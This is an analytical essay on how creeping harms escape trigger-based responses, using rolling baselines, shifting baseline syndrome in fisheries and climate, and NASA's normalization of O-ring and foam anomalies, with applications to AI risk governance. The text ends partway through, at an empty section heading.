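# Shifting Baselines and Creeping Harms That Never Trigger a Response

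## Why a harm can grow without setting off a response

A creeping harm builds up through many small steps, none of which looks alarming alone. Antibiotic resistance is a familiar example. No single prescription does noticeable damage, but years of overprescription have bred bacteria that the drugs no longer kill. Governments, companies and the press mostly react to events, such as a crash, a data leak or a death, and a creeping harm can grow for years without causing one. The problem has a long history in aviation and public health. Researchers now study it in artificial intelligence too, where possible examples include lost skills, weakening human control and declining trust.

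A trigger is a condition, agreed in advance, under which someone must investigate or act. A baseline is the past state that people compare the present with. If a school district promises to review its reading program whenever test scores fall 5 points below last year's, the 5-point fall is the trigger and last year's scores are the baseline.

### A policy built around shocks

Resilience, one influential approach to AI policy, means building society's capacity to absorb harm, respond and recover, instead of restricting the technology in advance. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued for it in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, and think people can keep control of it without drastic intervention.

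Their definition of resilience comes from two legal scholars, Marchant and Stevens (2017), writing in *Resilience*. They sorted the ways of governing a new technology into four kinds. Risk analysis and precaution work before any harm occurs, while liability and resilience work afterwards. Resilience, in its simplest form, is "the capacity of a system to deal with harm", and a resilient system can take a shock and go on doing what it did before. For example, when a storm hits a resilient power grid, few households lose electricity and the company reconnects them quickly. The planning happens early, but the costly part is "not triggered until actual harm occurs".

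This suits storms, since people can recognize a storm without a rule for identifying one. Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same view to AI. *AI as Normal Technology* describes harm as coming from incidents in deployed systems, whether accidents or attacks, and from shocks such as a sudden jump in attackers' capabilities or the theft of a company's model.

The same essay lists many risks that mostly do not arrive as sudden shocks, including entrenched discrimination, poorer working conditions, a widening gap between rich and poor, concentration of power, mass surveillance, a weaker press, unreliable information, and a loss of trust and of democratic freedoms. Narayanan and Kapoor write that these risks are "far more important" than the catastrophic ones if AI is a normal technology. A policy that relies on shocks to prompt action is therefore worst suited to catching the harms they rank highest.

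They do propose measures relevant to these harms, including protection for the press and for labor markets, early warning systems and duties to report adverse events. But they don't say how far any particular indicator would have to move before someone had to act. They also provide good evidence of the difficulty. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, draws its cases from news reports, so it misses harms that never make the news. Incident-reporting laws also require an event to report. And they contrast cars with social media, noting that investigators can usually trace a crash to a faulty product, whereas research on the harms of social media remains contested and regulators have been slow to act.

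In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) conceded that they had presented resilience as a way to handle potential catastrophes and "should have been clearer" that it also matters for "more diffuse risks". They did not say how it would work for those risks. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they again used cyberattacks and bioweapons as examples, and asked governments for stronger justification when restricting activity because of anticipated rather than demonstrated harms. This is a sensible guard against panic, and they cite the failed attempts to restrict encryption software, but it does not fit creeping harms well, because those tend to be demonstrated late. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) called resilience "the most neglected component" of the defenses against AI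 risk.

Resilience does not require waiting for a shock. Marchant and Stevens also include mandatory periodic reviews and sunset clauses among their tools, and both follow a set schedule.

### How a rolling baseline hides a steady loss

Suppose an index of some valuable skill has stood at 100 for years and then starts to fall by 1 point a year. An agency compares each year's value with the average of the previous five years and has promised to investigate if the value falls 5 points below that average.

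| Year | Index | Average of previous five years | Gap | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 97 | 99.4 | 2.4 | 3 |
| 5 | 95 | 98 | 3 | 5 |
| 10 | 90 | 93 | 3 | 10 |
| 20 | 80 | 83 | 3 | 20 |

At first the gap widens, because the average still contains years from before the decline. By year five the average is also falling by 1 point a year, so the gap stays at 3 points and never triggers an investigation. After 20 years the index has lost 20 points, four times the amount that was supposed to trigger one.

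The general form takes one step of arithmetic. Let the index fall by *d* points a year and let the baseline be the average of the previous *w* years. Last year's value was higher than this year's by *d*, the value from two years ago by 2*d*, and so on back to *wd*. The average of those differences is the gap:

gap = *d*(*w* + 1)/2

Once the window has filled, the gap depends on how fast the index is falling, not on how long it has been falling or how much has been lost. With a five-year window, a 5-point trigger fires only if the index falls by at least 1⅔ points a year, so any slower steady decline can continue until nothing is left without setting it off.

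The agency would investigate a sudden loss of 6 points but never a gradual loss of 20. If the index drops 6 points in one year and then holds steady, that drop sets off the trigger immediately. Five years later, the average has fallen to the new level, so the gap is zero even though the index has not recovered.

A baseline like this, recalculated from recent periods, is called a rolling baseline. Lengthening the window to nine years would catch a decline of 1 point a year, but catching a decline of half a point a year would take a nineteen-year window. A fixed baseline, set once and changed only by an open decision, can catch even slow declines because the gap from the original 100 is the total loss. At 1 point a year, the trigger fires in year five.

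AI companies already use something close to a rolling baseline. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), many developers of the most advanced models now assess marginal risk, the difference in risk relative to a chosen baseline. Some use human performance as the baseline, some use competitors' models, and some use their own previous model. The last choice is the formula with *w* = 1, so each release in a series can pass with a small gap while the total risk climbs. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warned that taking existing models as the baseline "could easily lead to an exponential growth in risk", especially for open-weight models, which developers cannot withdraw once people have downloaded them. The growth is exponential only if each release may add a fixed percentage to the risk of the one before. If each release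 may add only a fixed amount, risk grows more slowly, but still without limit.

### Other ways a trigger can fail

A moving baseline is the easiest failure to write down, but a trigger can stay silent for several separate reasons:

- The baseline moves, as in the example above. It can also move in people's heads, with no formula involved, when they do not know or remember the earlier state.
- The standard moves. The index crosses the 5-point line, nothing bad follows, and the organization decides that 8 points is acceptable too.
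- Someone stays below the line on purpose. A company or a government that knows where the trigger sits can take 4 points, wait, and take 4 more.
- Noise hides the trend. If the index bounces around by several points from year to year, a fall of 1 point looks like chance. Tightening the trigger enough to catch it brings false alarms, when the trigger fires although nothing has changed.
- Nobody measures the thing at all, so there is no index to compare with anything.

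These failures need different fixes. A fixed baseline doesn't stop a standard from slipping, and careful statistics don't help without data. Several can occur together, which makes it hard to say afterwards why nobody acted.

### Threats that grow without attention

Crisis management researchers encountered the same problem well before the current debate about AI. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard, 2020) proposed the concept of a creeping crisis. Such a crisis threatens something that a society values or needs to survive. It develops gradually, can spread from place to place, and gives early warning through smaller incidents, but attention to it rises and falls and the authorities do too little about it. Creeping crises start and end slowly, whereas most crisis research concerns those that start and end fast.

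Their account usefully separates the build-up of a threat from the attention people pay to it, because a threat can grow for years while getting little attention. American politicians long avoided speaking of AIDS, and the Reagan administration began to treat it as a full-blown health crisis only after the film star Rock Hudson died of it in 1985. In the Netherlands, experts had warned for years about organized crime, but politicians made it a priority only after gunmen killed the lawyer Derk Wiersum in September 2019. Each death drew attention to a threat that was much the same as it had been the day before. Agreeing on a trigger in advance is an attempt to tie attention to the growth of the threat, so that the response does not have to wait for a famous victim.

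Triggers have limits here as well. Boin and colleagues point out that treating a symptom can make attention fade while the underlying threat recovers. They also observe that a society may recognize a creeping crisis and still choose to live with it because too many people depend on whatever produces it. Their examples include cheap antibiotics and carbon-emitting vehicles. Better measurement would do little to change that choice. The definition of a creeping crisis is also a problem because it includes the inadequate response. Strictly applied, it excludes slow threats that officials caught early, which are the cases one would most like to learn from.

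The best-known statement of the problem for AI is the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). It distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity could not recover. Under the decisive hypothesis, the catastrophe comes abruptly, typically through a superintelligent system that people cannot control. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and interact, wearing down society's ability to recover until a "triggering event" causes a collapse. "Triggering event" here means the final shock, not an agreed condition for acting.

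Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative route with a scenario set in 2040. Manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, economic instability and rights violations have all worsened for years, each apparently survivable. Then an AI-driven cyberattack takes down power grids on three continents. Markets that were already unstable collapse, people who no longer trust what they read cannot coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into wars. The scenario is a thought experiment and includes no estimate of its likelihood, but it shows why a policy of recovering from shocks might not achieve recovery, since the slow damage uses up the capacity to recover before the shock comes.

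An obvious objection is that nobody could track so many interacting effects. Kasirzadeh replies that the complexity is a reason for better monitoring, and proposes a network of bodies that would each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators track systemic risk. The proposal does not say where the critical thresholds should lie. In a footnote Kasirzadeh suggests updating them regularly to reflect new developments and shifts in society. That seems risky to me​​​​​​​

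## How people come to treat a decline as normal

People who judge the present by what they remember are using a rolling baseline, even if they never chose to. The baseline moves as their memories fade and as younger people replace older ones. Researchers use the term "shifting baseline syndrome" for the resulting drop in what people accept as normal. Most of the evidence concerns fish, wildlife and the weather, where researchers can sometimes check people's beliefs against catch or temperature records.

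### Fisheries scientists and their first year at work

The idea of shifting baselines comes from fisheries science. Pauly (1995) argued in *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries* that researchers tend to treat the fish stocks they found at the start of their careers as the natural state and measure later losses against them.

People can come to treat a decline as normal without anyone being careless. Suppose a scientist starts work when a fish stock is already somewhat depleted, having never seen it larger. Over the next forty years the stock shrinks further, and the scientist correctly records the loss since that first year. A successor then takes the smaller stock as the starting point, so the new comparison leaves out everything lost before the successor arrived.

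Suppose a stock loses 1 point a year, and a profession has equal numbers of people who joined one year ago, two years ago, and so on up to forty. If each person compares today with the year they joined, the average perceived loss is (40 + 1)/2, or 20.5 points. After 80 years the average is still 20.5, although the stock has lost 80 points. Members also disagree about the size of the loss, because the newest have seen a loss of 1 point and the oldest a loss of 40.

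This assumes that nobody consults old records or believes older colleagues, which is why anecdotes about past catches interested Pauly. But old records are often missing. *Shifting baseline syndrome*, by Soga and Gaston, lists the lack of historical data among the main causes of the problem, along with people spending less time in nature and knowing less about it. Most European biodiversity monitoring schemes began late in the 20th century, when human impacts were already more than half their current size. Even an official who consults the data therefore measures change from a depleted state.

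The same review gives the Dogger Bank, a shallow part of the North Sea, as an example. People have been altering it since before the 16th century and its fish have long been declining, yet officials developed its conservation targets using only present-day data. Such targets are easier to meet, and an agency that has met them has little reason to do more, so the next generation may start from an even lower level.

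People can also get used to having too much of something. In north-central Arizona, a century without regular fires had made the pine forests unusually dense, and rural residents who lived near them were less likely to support thinning. The researchers inferred that these residents had become used to dense forest and had trouble seeing thinned forest as healthy.

### Two kinds of forgetting

Papworth and colleagues (2009), in *Evidence for shifting baseline syndrome in conservation*, distinguished two ways a baseline can shift. In generational amnesia, older people do not pass on what they know, so younger people never learn that things were different. A 20-year-old may never have heard, for example, that sparrows used to be common. In personal amnesia, people who lived through a change update their idea of normal and forget what they saw, as when a 70-year-old who saw sparrows decline now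 thinks there were always this few. An older neighbor could tell the 20-year-old how common sparrows once were, but only if the neighbor still remembers.

Papworth and colleagues also set conditions for claiming that generational or personal amnesia has occurred. For both, the environment must really have changed, and people's perceptions must fit the biological data. To show generational amnesia, a researcher must then find that perceptions differ by age or experience. To show personal amnesia, the researcher must find people who lived through the change but describe the past as being like the present.

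If older people report a steeper decline than younger people do, the young may be missing something, or the old may be romanticizing their youth. Research on the supposed decline of morality has found that people sometimes perceive declines that never happened. Only an independent record can settle which group is right. Papworth's team surveyed a Yorkshire village and found that younger residents were less aware than older ones of how the numbers of common birds had changed over the previous 20 years. Imperial College London's *Village bird study highlights loss of wildlife knowledge* reported the finding but cautioned that memories of past conditions "can be warped by time" and cannot replace long-term monitoring.

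### What fishers of different ages report

Fish stocks in Mexico's Gulf of California have fallen by at least 60% in 50 years. In the best-known survey, Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues (2005) asked 108 fishers there, from three generations, which species and fishing sites had once been plentiful but were now depleted. The youngest named about a quarter as many as the oldest. A later study, *Quantifying Species Abundance Trends in the Northern Gulf of California*, also found that older fishers tended to perceive a larger decline since 1970.

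In *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries*, Bender, Machado and colleagues (2014) interviewed 214 fishermen in Arraial do Cabo, a fishing town in southeastern Brazil, and compared their answers with 16 years of bluefish landing data and with divers' underwater counts. This comparison brought the study closer to meeting the conditions for generational amnesia. Both records showed declines, and the divers had not recorded the large parrotfish *Scarus trispinosus* since 1995.

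The fishermen's own standards had fallen with the stock. Among those who fished with lines, a good day's catch of bluefish was about 1,200 kg in the 1960s, 970 kg in the 1980s and 370 kg by the time of the interviews. The less experienced men also named far fewer species as overexploited:

| Fishing method | Beginners | Intermediate | Experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 2.0 | 5.5 | 10.5 |
| Beach net | 2.3 | 6.0 | 9.0 |
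| Spear | 1.4 | 5.8 | 8.9 |

These averages need care because a man who has fished for 30 years has had more time to watch species disappear. He would name more of them even if everyone remembered perfectly and talked freely. His best-ever day is also likely to be better because he has had more days. About 83% of the fishermen agreed that the fish had become scarcer, so the beginners mostly knew that there had been a decline. They underestimated how many species it had affected, which is a milder kind of ignorance than the word "amnesia" suggests, though it could still lead them to accept a weak recovery target.

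### Seventy-three studies together

Soga and Gaston (2024) gathered 73 studies from 30 countries to find out how common the pattern is (*Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*). The studies contained 77 measures of how people of different ages perceived their environment, 13 of which gave unclear or conflicting results. Older people held the higher baseline in 55 of the other 64, or 86%. If age made no difference, about half would go each way, and a split this lopsided would be very unlikely. The figure was 22 of 23 for the depletion of natural resources, mostly fish, and 24 of 31 for climate change.

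These totals come from vote counting, which records only the direction of each result. A tiny, statistically insignificant difference among 30 farmers counts as much as a huge one among 1,000. The totals therefore give no estimate of how far baselines have shifted, which varies widely between studies. In one Alaskan study, the share of people who perceived worse water quality and less available water was over 70% lower in the younger generations than in the older ones, while some studies elsewhere found almost no difference. Leaving out the unclear results also makes the pattern look more consistent than it is. Counting them as failures to find the effect lowers the overall share from 86% to 71%, and the share for climate change from 77% to 57%.

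The underlying studies were only moderately good, averaging 2.0 out of 5 on a standard quality scale. Only half of them considered any other factor, such as gender, that might explain the difference between age groups. Publication bias is also a concern, because fisheries researchers often set out to find differences by age or experience, and those who found none may never have published. The most striking figure, 22 of 23, is therefore the most open to doubt. About 80% of the measures came from people such as farmers and fishers, so the synthesis provides much less evidence about officials or the general public.

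A more basic problem is that all 73 studies surveyed people at a single point in time. A 25-year-old and a 65-year-old differ in age but also grew up in different decades. Perhaps young people in every era pay less attention to their surroundings and catch up later. Surveys would then always find a gap between young and old, even if the population's average baseline stayed the same. To show that the average had moved, researchers would need to ask the population the same questions again years later.

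Soga and Gaston also considered whether older people had misremembered. They thought this unlikely to matter much, because almost all the studies took place where the environment was deteriorating. That is a fair reason to doubt that older people invented the decline, but it doesn't show that they remembered its size correctly. Most of the studies lacked the historical data to check.

Even so, I would be surprised if the whole pattern were an artifact. It appears across continents and income levels, and studies with independent records, such as the Brazilian one, also find it. But it isn't universal. In *Forest Degradation as a Potential Driver of Shifting Baseline Syndrome* (2026), da Silva, Centeno-Alvarado and colleagues compared two rural communities in northeastern Brazil, one beside a badly degraded forest and one beside a forest that a sugarcane company protects. They asked residents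 to name medicinal plants and then judge whether each of ten native woody species had become more or less available since their childhood or first contact with it. They expected a wider gap between young and old beside the degraded forest, but perceptions were fairly stable across age groups.

People in these communities learn about medicinal plants largely from one another, so the young may have inherited an accurate picture. The team found signs that the networks for passing on this knowledge were more robust beside the protected forest. But young and old would also agree if everyone had forgotten equally, so their agreement alone is hard to interpret. Two communities are also too few to separate the effect of the forest from that of their other differences.

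### Headlines about giant fish

If baselines slip because people rely on memory, they should slip less for people who work from written records. Francis, Howard and colleagues (2019) offer a rough test in *Shifting headlines?*, which uses 266 English-language newspaper articles, printed between 1869 and 2015, whose headlines called a caught fish "giant", "monster" or something similar. They divided the size of each fish by the largest recorded for its species. If reporters' idea of a giant had shrunk along with the fish, this ratio should have fallen over time.

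Among the fish that were longest relative to the maximum for their species, roughly the top fifth, relative length declined, but there was no clear trend among the rest. The fish showed no overall decline in weight. The reported lengths of open-ocean sharks and game fish such as tuna held steady, while those of whale sharks, manta rays and other famous large species declined. Fish in this last group averaged 56% of the maximum length for their species, compared with 72% across all the articles.

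Francis and colleagues think the most likely reason for the weak result is that journalists check their facts. A reporter who looks up the record for a species is using a fixed baseline, which doesn't depend on what local fishers caught last summer. The exception, the whale shark, fits this explanation reasonably well, because it is so much larger than almost any other fish that a reporter can call one a giant without looking up how big the species gets.

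The study did not observe what reporters looked up, so this remains a plausible guess. Boats with better equipment may still be finding the last very big fish, and people now use their phones to photograph catches that journalists would once never have heard about. The data are also limited, since more than half of the articles date from 2000 or later and the group of famous large species included only 23 length measurements. The researchers tested nine points in the size distribution for several groups of fish, so a few of the apparent declines could be due to chance.

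### How fast normal can move

Pauly's process takes place over careers, but people seem to adjust to the weather much faster. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, studied 2.18 billion Twitter posts sent by 12.8 million users in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They used a list of weather words to find posts about the weather, and treated the number of such posts in a county each week as a sign of how remarkable people found the temperature.

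They then compared each week's temperature with the average for the same county and week of the year in 1981–1990. Some counties and seasons had warmed a lot since then, while others had barely warmed or had even cooled. This variation let the researchers test whether people comment less on an unusual temperature after several years of it. They controlled for rain, humidity, cloud cover, the number of Twitter users, lasting differences between counties, and the season in each state.

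People commented more on the weather when a cold week was colder than its 1980s average, but this effect faded as similar cold recurred and was gone after more than five years. The effect of unusual heat in humid places faded even faster, though that estimate is less precise. Moore and colleagues inferred from the cold-weather pattern that people judged what was normal by the weather of two to eight years earlier, giving the most weight to years two to four.

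A norm based on recent years is a rolling baseline, and Moore and colleagues used 40 climate simulations of a high-emissions future to see how much warming such a baseline would hide. In the simulations, the United States warmed a great deal over the century relative to a fixed 1981–2010 baseline, but the average year was only slightly warmer than the moving norm, and 26% of years were cooler.

However, people might stop remarking on strange weather because they have successfully adapted to it, for example by buying air conditioners or better coats. A policy that reacted to every departure from 1980s weather would then waste effort on a problem people had already solved.

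To separate the two possibilities, Moore and colleagues measured mood by taking the posts that contained no weather words and using two standard programs to score how positive or negative the language was. Extreme temperatures made it more negative. If people had adapted, this effect should have faded along with the comments about the weather. But the same temperatures still lowered people's mood even after five to ten years of similar conditions, long after people had stopped remarking on them. The researchers concluded that people had come to expect the conditions without becoming much better at coping with them. Because of this normalization, the absence of complaints is poor evidence that a harm has gone away.

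The finding has limits. The posts cover less than three years, so the study compares places with different recent histories rather than following the same people as their expectations change. The tone of a tweet is a crude measure of harm. Air conditioning might prevent deaths from heat while leaving people just as irritable, and their tweets would not show the improvement. Moore and colleagues also warn that storms, floods and wildfires may be harder to get used to than ordinary warmth. In a preliminary analysis, they found that belief in climate change was related to temperatures measured against the recent norm, even after they accounted for warming since the 1980s. But the study measured only comments about the weather in any depth, and these are different from belief in climate change or support for a policy.

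### When the category stretches

Related experiments show that people's idea of what belongs in a category can shift, just as a remembered baseline can. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), the psychologists David Levari, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues showed people a long series of dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each one was blue. For some participants, the blue dots gradually became rare. Those participants widened their category of blue to include dots they had earlier called purple.

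The same thing happened with harder judgments. When threatening faces became rare, participants started to see neutral faces as threatening. When unethical research proposals became rare, they rejected proposals they would previously have approved. Neither warning people about the effect nor paying them to stay consistent prevented it.

Levari and colleagues presented this mainly to explain why people fail to notice progress. As a problem shrinks, people count milder cases, so the total seems not to fall. A creeping harm is nearly the opposite, because bad cases become more common. But the team also ran the dot experiment in reverse. When blue dots became more common, people called fewer borderline dots blue. If judgments about harm work the same way, people will stop counting minor errors or abuses as these multiply, and a tally that depends on their reports will understate the increase.

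The main experimental result also applies to things that are being lost. It implies that when large fish become rare, people will start calling medium-sized fish large. Francis and colleagues looked for this shift in the headlines and mostly did not find it, perhaps because a reporter can look up the record for a species, while participants judging dots by eye had no such reference.

These experiments provide only limited evidence. They lasted a laboratory session, not years, and the test with increasing prevalence used only colored dots. They also measured how people label individual cases, not how much harm people will tolerate. A fisherman, for example, may call a 370 kg catch excellent and still want the stock to recover.

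## How organizations come to accept what their rules forbade

Even when people can look up a written rule rather than rely on memory, their organization can come to accept larger and larger departures from it because nothing bad has followed. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Her book is about the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board.

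### How the limit on O-ring damage moved

The shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters were built in segments. A pair of rubber O-rings, each about 0.28 inches thick, sealed each joint to keep hot gas from escaping. The designers did not intend the gas to damage the rings at all, so any erosion was a departure from the design.

| Launch | What engineers found afterwards | What NASA and its contractor decided |
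|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eaten 0.053 inches into one ring | Fix the putty that shields the rings and keep flying |
| February 1984 | Erosion in two joints | Keep flying, because calculations put the worst possible erosion at 0.090 inches and a ring missing 0.095 inches still sealed in a laboratory test |
| January 1985 | Gas had blown past two primary rings after the coldest launch so far | Keep flying, because the condition is undesirable but acceptable |
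| April 1985 | A primary ring had lost 0.171 inches and failed to seal, and gas had begun to erode the backup ring | Impose a formal launch constraint in July, then waive it for each later flight |

In 1981 any erosion of the space shuttle's O-rings was a surprise. By 1984 it was a known effect with a calculated maximum. A year later erosion reached nearly twice that maximum, and the flights continued. Yet the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident noted that NASA had given the O-rings a more severe rating, "Criticality 1", in December 1982. That rating meant the part had no backup and its failure could destroy the shuttle.

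In *System Effects*, a later chapter on NASA's two shuttle accidents, Vaughan explains how accepting one anomaly leads to accepting the next. An anomaly appears, engineers analyze it, and managers judge the risk acceptable. The shuttle comes back safely, which seems to confirm the judgment, and the decision becomes the precedent for the next one. Each review therefore uses a rolling baseline with a window of one flight, comparing the latest damage with what the previous review accepted.

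The warnings were also hard to interpret at the time. A flight with damage was often followed by one with little or none, so each fix seemed to have worked. The damage of January 1985 came after extraordinary cold, which engineers did not expect to recur. Once erosion had occurred often enough, it looked normal for the joint. Because the shuttle had anomalies on many parts on every mission, the erosion did not stand out.

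This could continue without anyone hiding anything. According to Vaughan, everyone at the agency knew about the erosion, but senior officials had no independent way to judge it. They relied on analyses from the same project groups that had already accepted the risk, much as regulators of the Boeing 737 MAX later relied on its manufacturer. NASA's internal safety office got its money and authority from the agency it was checking and could not run its own tests. An outside safety panel was independent but inspected infrequently. Vaughan calls this "structural secrecy" because the way the organization divided work and information concealed how serious the problem was.

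On the night before the launch, engineers at the contractor, Morton Thiokol, warned that cold could stiffen the rubber. *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter in a history of NASA's Marshall center, recounts how company executives and Marshall managers rejected a delay. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the engineers lacked the data to convince them. Erosion had been accepted for years by then, so the people who wanted to delay the launch had to prove that flying was unsafe.

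### What recurred before Columbia

On February 1, 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing its crew of seven. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and broken a hole in the left wing. The original design requirements did not allow debris to hit the shuttle, but foam may have come loose on every mission. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003) reported that one part of the tank, the left bipod ramp, had shed foam on 10% of the flights for which there was visible evidence. A few days after the accident, shuttle program manager Ron Dittemore held up a similar piece of foam and said that he doubted it was the cause and that "we were comfortable with it."

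NASA made many changes after Challenger, including recording anomalies to track them over time and letting engineers take part in every level of flight review. But local safety offices still got their funding from the activities they oversaw, although the commission had asked for an independent office. Budget cuts later shrank the safety staff again, while the International Space Station added deadlines. As safe flights accumulated, people went back to treating the shuttle as a proven vehicle, and many at NASA believed the reforms had made it a different agency. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that staff had tolerated foam loss "without sufficient engineering justification".

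A second accident with the same organizational causes supports Vaughan's theory less strongly than it seems to, because Vaughan worked on the board's staff and, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, largely wrote the chapter comparing the accidents. The interpretation therefore depends largely on Vaughan, although the history of foam losses and budget cuts does not.

### Drift under pressure

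Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, gave a different account of how organizations slide toward accidents in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He modeled an organization's daily work as a point moving inside three boundaries. Beyond the first, the organization goes broke; beyond the second, the staff have more work than they can bear; and beyond the third, operations are no longer safe.

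Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and workers look for easier ways to do their jobs. Both pressures tend to move the work toward the limit of what is safe. People constantly try small variations, and they tend to keep the ones that save money or effort.

Workers who skip safety checks get little warning of danger, because a well-designed system has several layers of protection. A worker who skips one check sees no harm as long as the other checks still work. But people in another department may be skipping those, for equally sensible local reasons. How close any one of them is to an accident then depends on what the others are doing, which they usually cannot see. Rasmussen thought disasters such as Bhopal and Chernobyl came from this kind of gradual move away from the rules, rather than from a coincidence of unrelated mistakes.

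Vaughan's account differs mainly in what people believe. Rasmussen's model can explain why a nurse skips a second check on a busy night even if the nurse still thinks the check is a good rule. NASA's engineers, as Vaughan describes them, had reviewed the evidence, followed the procedures, and believed the erosion was safe. More staff would help the nurse but would not by itself change the engineers' minds.

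In practice the two overlap. Vaughan also gives cost and schedule a large role, under the name "culture of production". Yet NASA did stop flights for obvious dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct in the main engine, but not for a thorough study of a problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. Pressure probably mattered most where the danger was ambiguous, which fits Rasmussen's advice to make the safety boundary visible. Rasmussen's model gives no way to measure the distance to that boundary, though, so it is hard to use as a trigger.

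### An experiment that failed to replicate

*When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) seemed to show the same slide in a laboratory. In the first of four experiments, 76 people looked at pictures of jars that each held about $10 in pennies and decided whether to approve someone else's estimate of the amount. To approve an estimate, they had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was accurate to within 10%.

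For half the participants, the estimates started out accurate and rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached $14 in round 11. The other half saw accurate estimates for ten rounds and then a sudden jump to $14. Both groups saw the same inflated estimates in the last six rounds. The gradual group approved 52% of them and the abrupt group 24%.

Participants earned 4% of any estimate they approved, but a computer checked one approval in ten and charged $5 for a bad one. Approving a $14 estimate therefore earned 56 cents, less an average penalty of 50 cents, so greed is not a very good explanation for the approvals. The other experiments varied the task:

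| Participants | Change to the task | Gradual group | Abrupt group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | After round 12, people made their own estimates | $11.14 on average | $10.23 on average |
| 148 | Half the people received a fixed fee, whatever they approved | 31% approved | 16% approved |
| 65 | People earned $1 for each correct judgment | 19% approved | 3% approved |

The percentages for the 148-person experiment are for participants paid the fixed fee. The 74-person experiment suggests that the gradual increase at least partly changed how much money people thought they saw in the jar. If so, they may have been misjudging the pennies more than lowering their ethical standards.

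The results no longer deserve much weight, because a direct replication of a representative study failed to confirm the original. Bazerman disclosed the failure in February 2025 on Many Co-Authors, a website where Francesca Gino's collaborators report where their data came from. He wrote that he had "lost faith in the paper's claims" and no longer stood by them. According to the same page, Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four experiments, and Bazerman never had access to the raw data. A Harvard investigation concluded that Gino had committed research misconduct in four other papers, according to *The Fraudulent Science of Success* in *The Atlantic*. Gino denies it, and the finding doesn't show that anything was wrong with the 2009 data.

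Research conflicts on whether people's own minor misconduct leads them to worse misconduct. Welsh and colleagues found in four experiments that getting away with small infractions made larger ones easier to justify, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect*. But in four experiments reported in *The Road to Bribery and Corruption*, people were more likely to commit severe corruption when the chance came abruptly than when minor acts had led up to it. The evidence for normalization of deviance therefore comes mostly from histories of real organizations.

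### Does the idea explain anything?

Historians who start from a disaster will nearly always find warnings that people accepted. The shuttle flew with anomalies on every mission, and most of them caused no accident. Determining whether accepting an anomaly makes an accident more likely requires counting the harmless acceptances too, which the two shuttle histories don't do. Vaughan recognizes the problem of hindsight and points out that an accident draws attention away from the mistakes that earlier reforms prevented. To limit hindsight, Vaughan reconstructed what engineers knew at the time of each decision.

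That method can test one explanation against another. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that NASA had "minimized" the joint problems in management briefings and reports, which suggests that managers played down a danger they understood. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, compared the repeated launches to Russian roulette. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan answered that "No one was playing 'Russian roulette'". She argued that engineering analysis and later successes had convinced people that it was safe to fly.

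The sociologist Charles Perrow objected, in the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, that talk of culture obscures the use of power. The best evidence for this is the night before the launch, when managers overruled engineers who did not accept the risk. Perrow's view explains the previous four years less well, because engineers themselves helped write the justifications for flying. Normalization seems a good explanation of how the joint stayed in service so long but a poor one of why the warning failed that night, and it doesn't predict which accepted anomaly will kill someone.

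### Telling drift from learning

Sometimes a rule is too strict, and an organization that relaxes it has learned something. AI developers make this argument when they revise their safety commitments. Learning and drift can look alike to people inside the organization, because they cite experience in both cases.

A run of safe outcomes is often weaker evidence than it feels. Challenger's last flight followed 24 shuttle launches without a disaster. If every launch had carried a 1-in-25 chance of disaster, the probability of 24 safe ones in a row would still have been (24/25)²⁴, or about 38%. All 24 also took place in warmer weather than Challenger's last flight, so they didn't directly test the joint at that temperature.

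In an appendix to the commission's report, Feynman argued that the erosion itself was a sign that something was wrong. NASA had cited a safety factor of three because one ring had eroded only a third of the way through its radius. But a safety factor is meant to allow for loads the designers did not foresee, so a bridge that cracks a third of the way through under a normal load does not have one. The rings, likewise, were never supposed to erode at all.

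When an organization departs from its own rule, it may help to ask whether it can explain the departure and say in advance what result would prove the explanation wrong. NASA partly met this standard in 1984, when its calculations put the worst possible O-ring erosion at 0.090 inches. The 0.171 inches of erosion found in April 1985 should then have counted as a failed prediction. Engineers instead found an explanation specific to the joint where it occurred, and the flights went on. That explanation may have been right, but a limit does little if the people who want to continue can always explain why it doesn't apply to the latest case.

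The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended that decisions about which risks to accept go to a technical authority with its own funding and no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA also set up an engineering center to go back to the start of the shuttle program and re-examine recurring anomalies that engineers had judged harmless. The center would compare decisions with the original evidence instead of the last precedent. Vaughan asked how it would get the clout to reverse long-established judgments about particular risks, and how it would deal with the continuing pressure to keep flying.

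### Reading a quiet period as proof of safety

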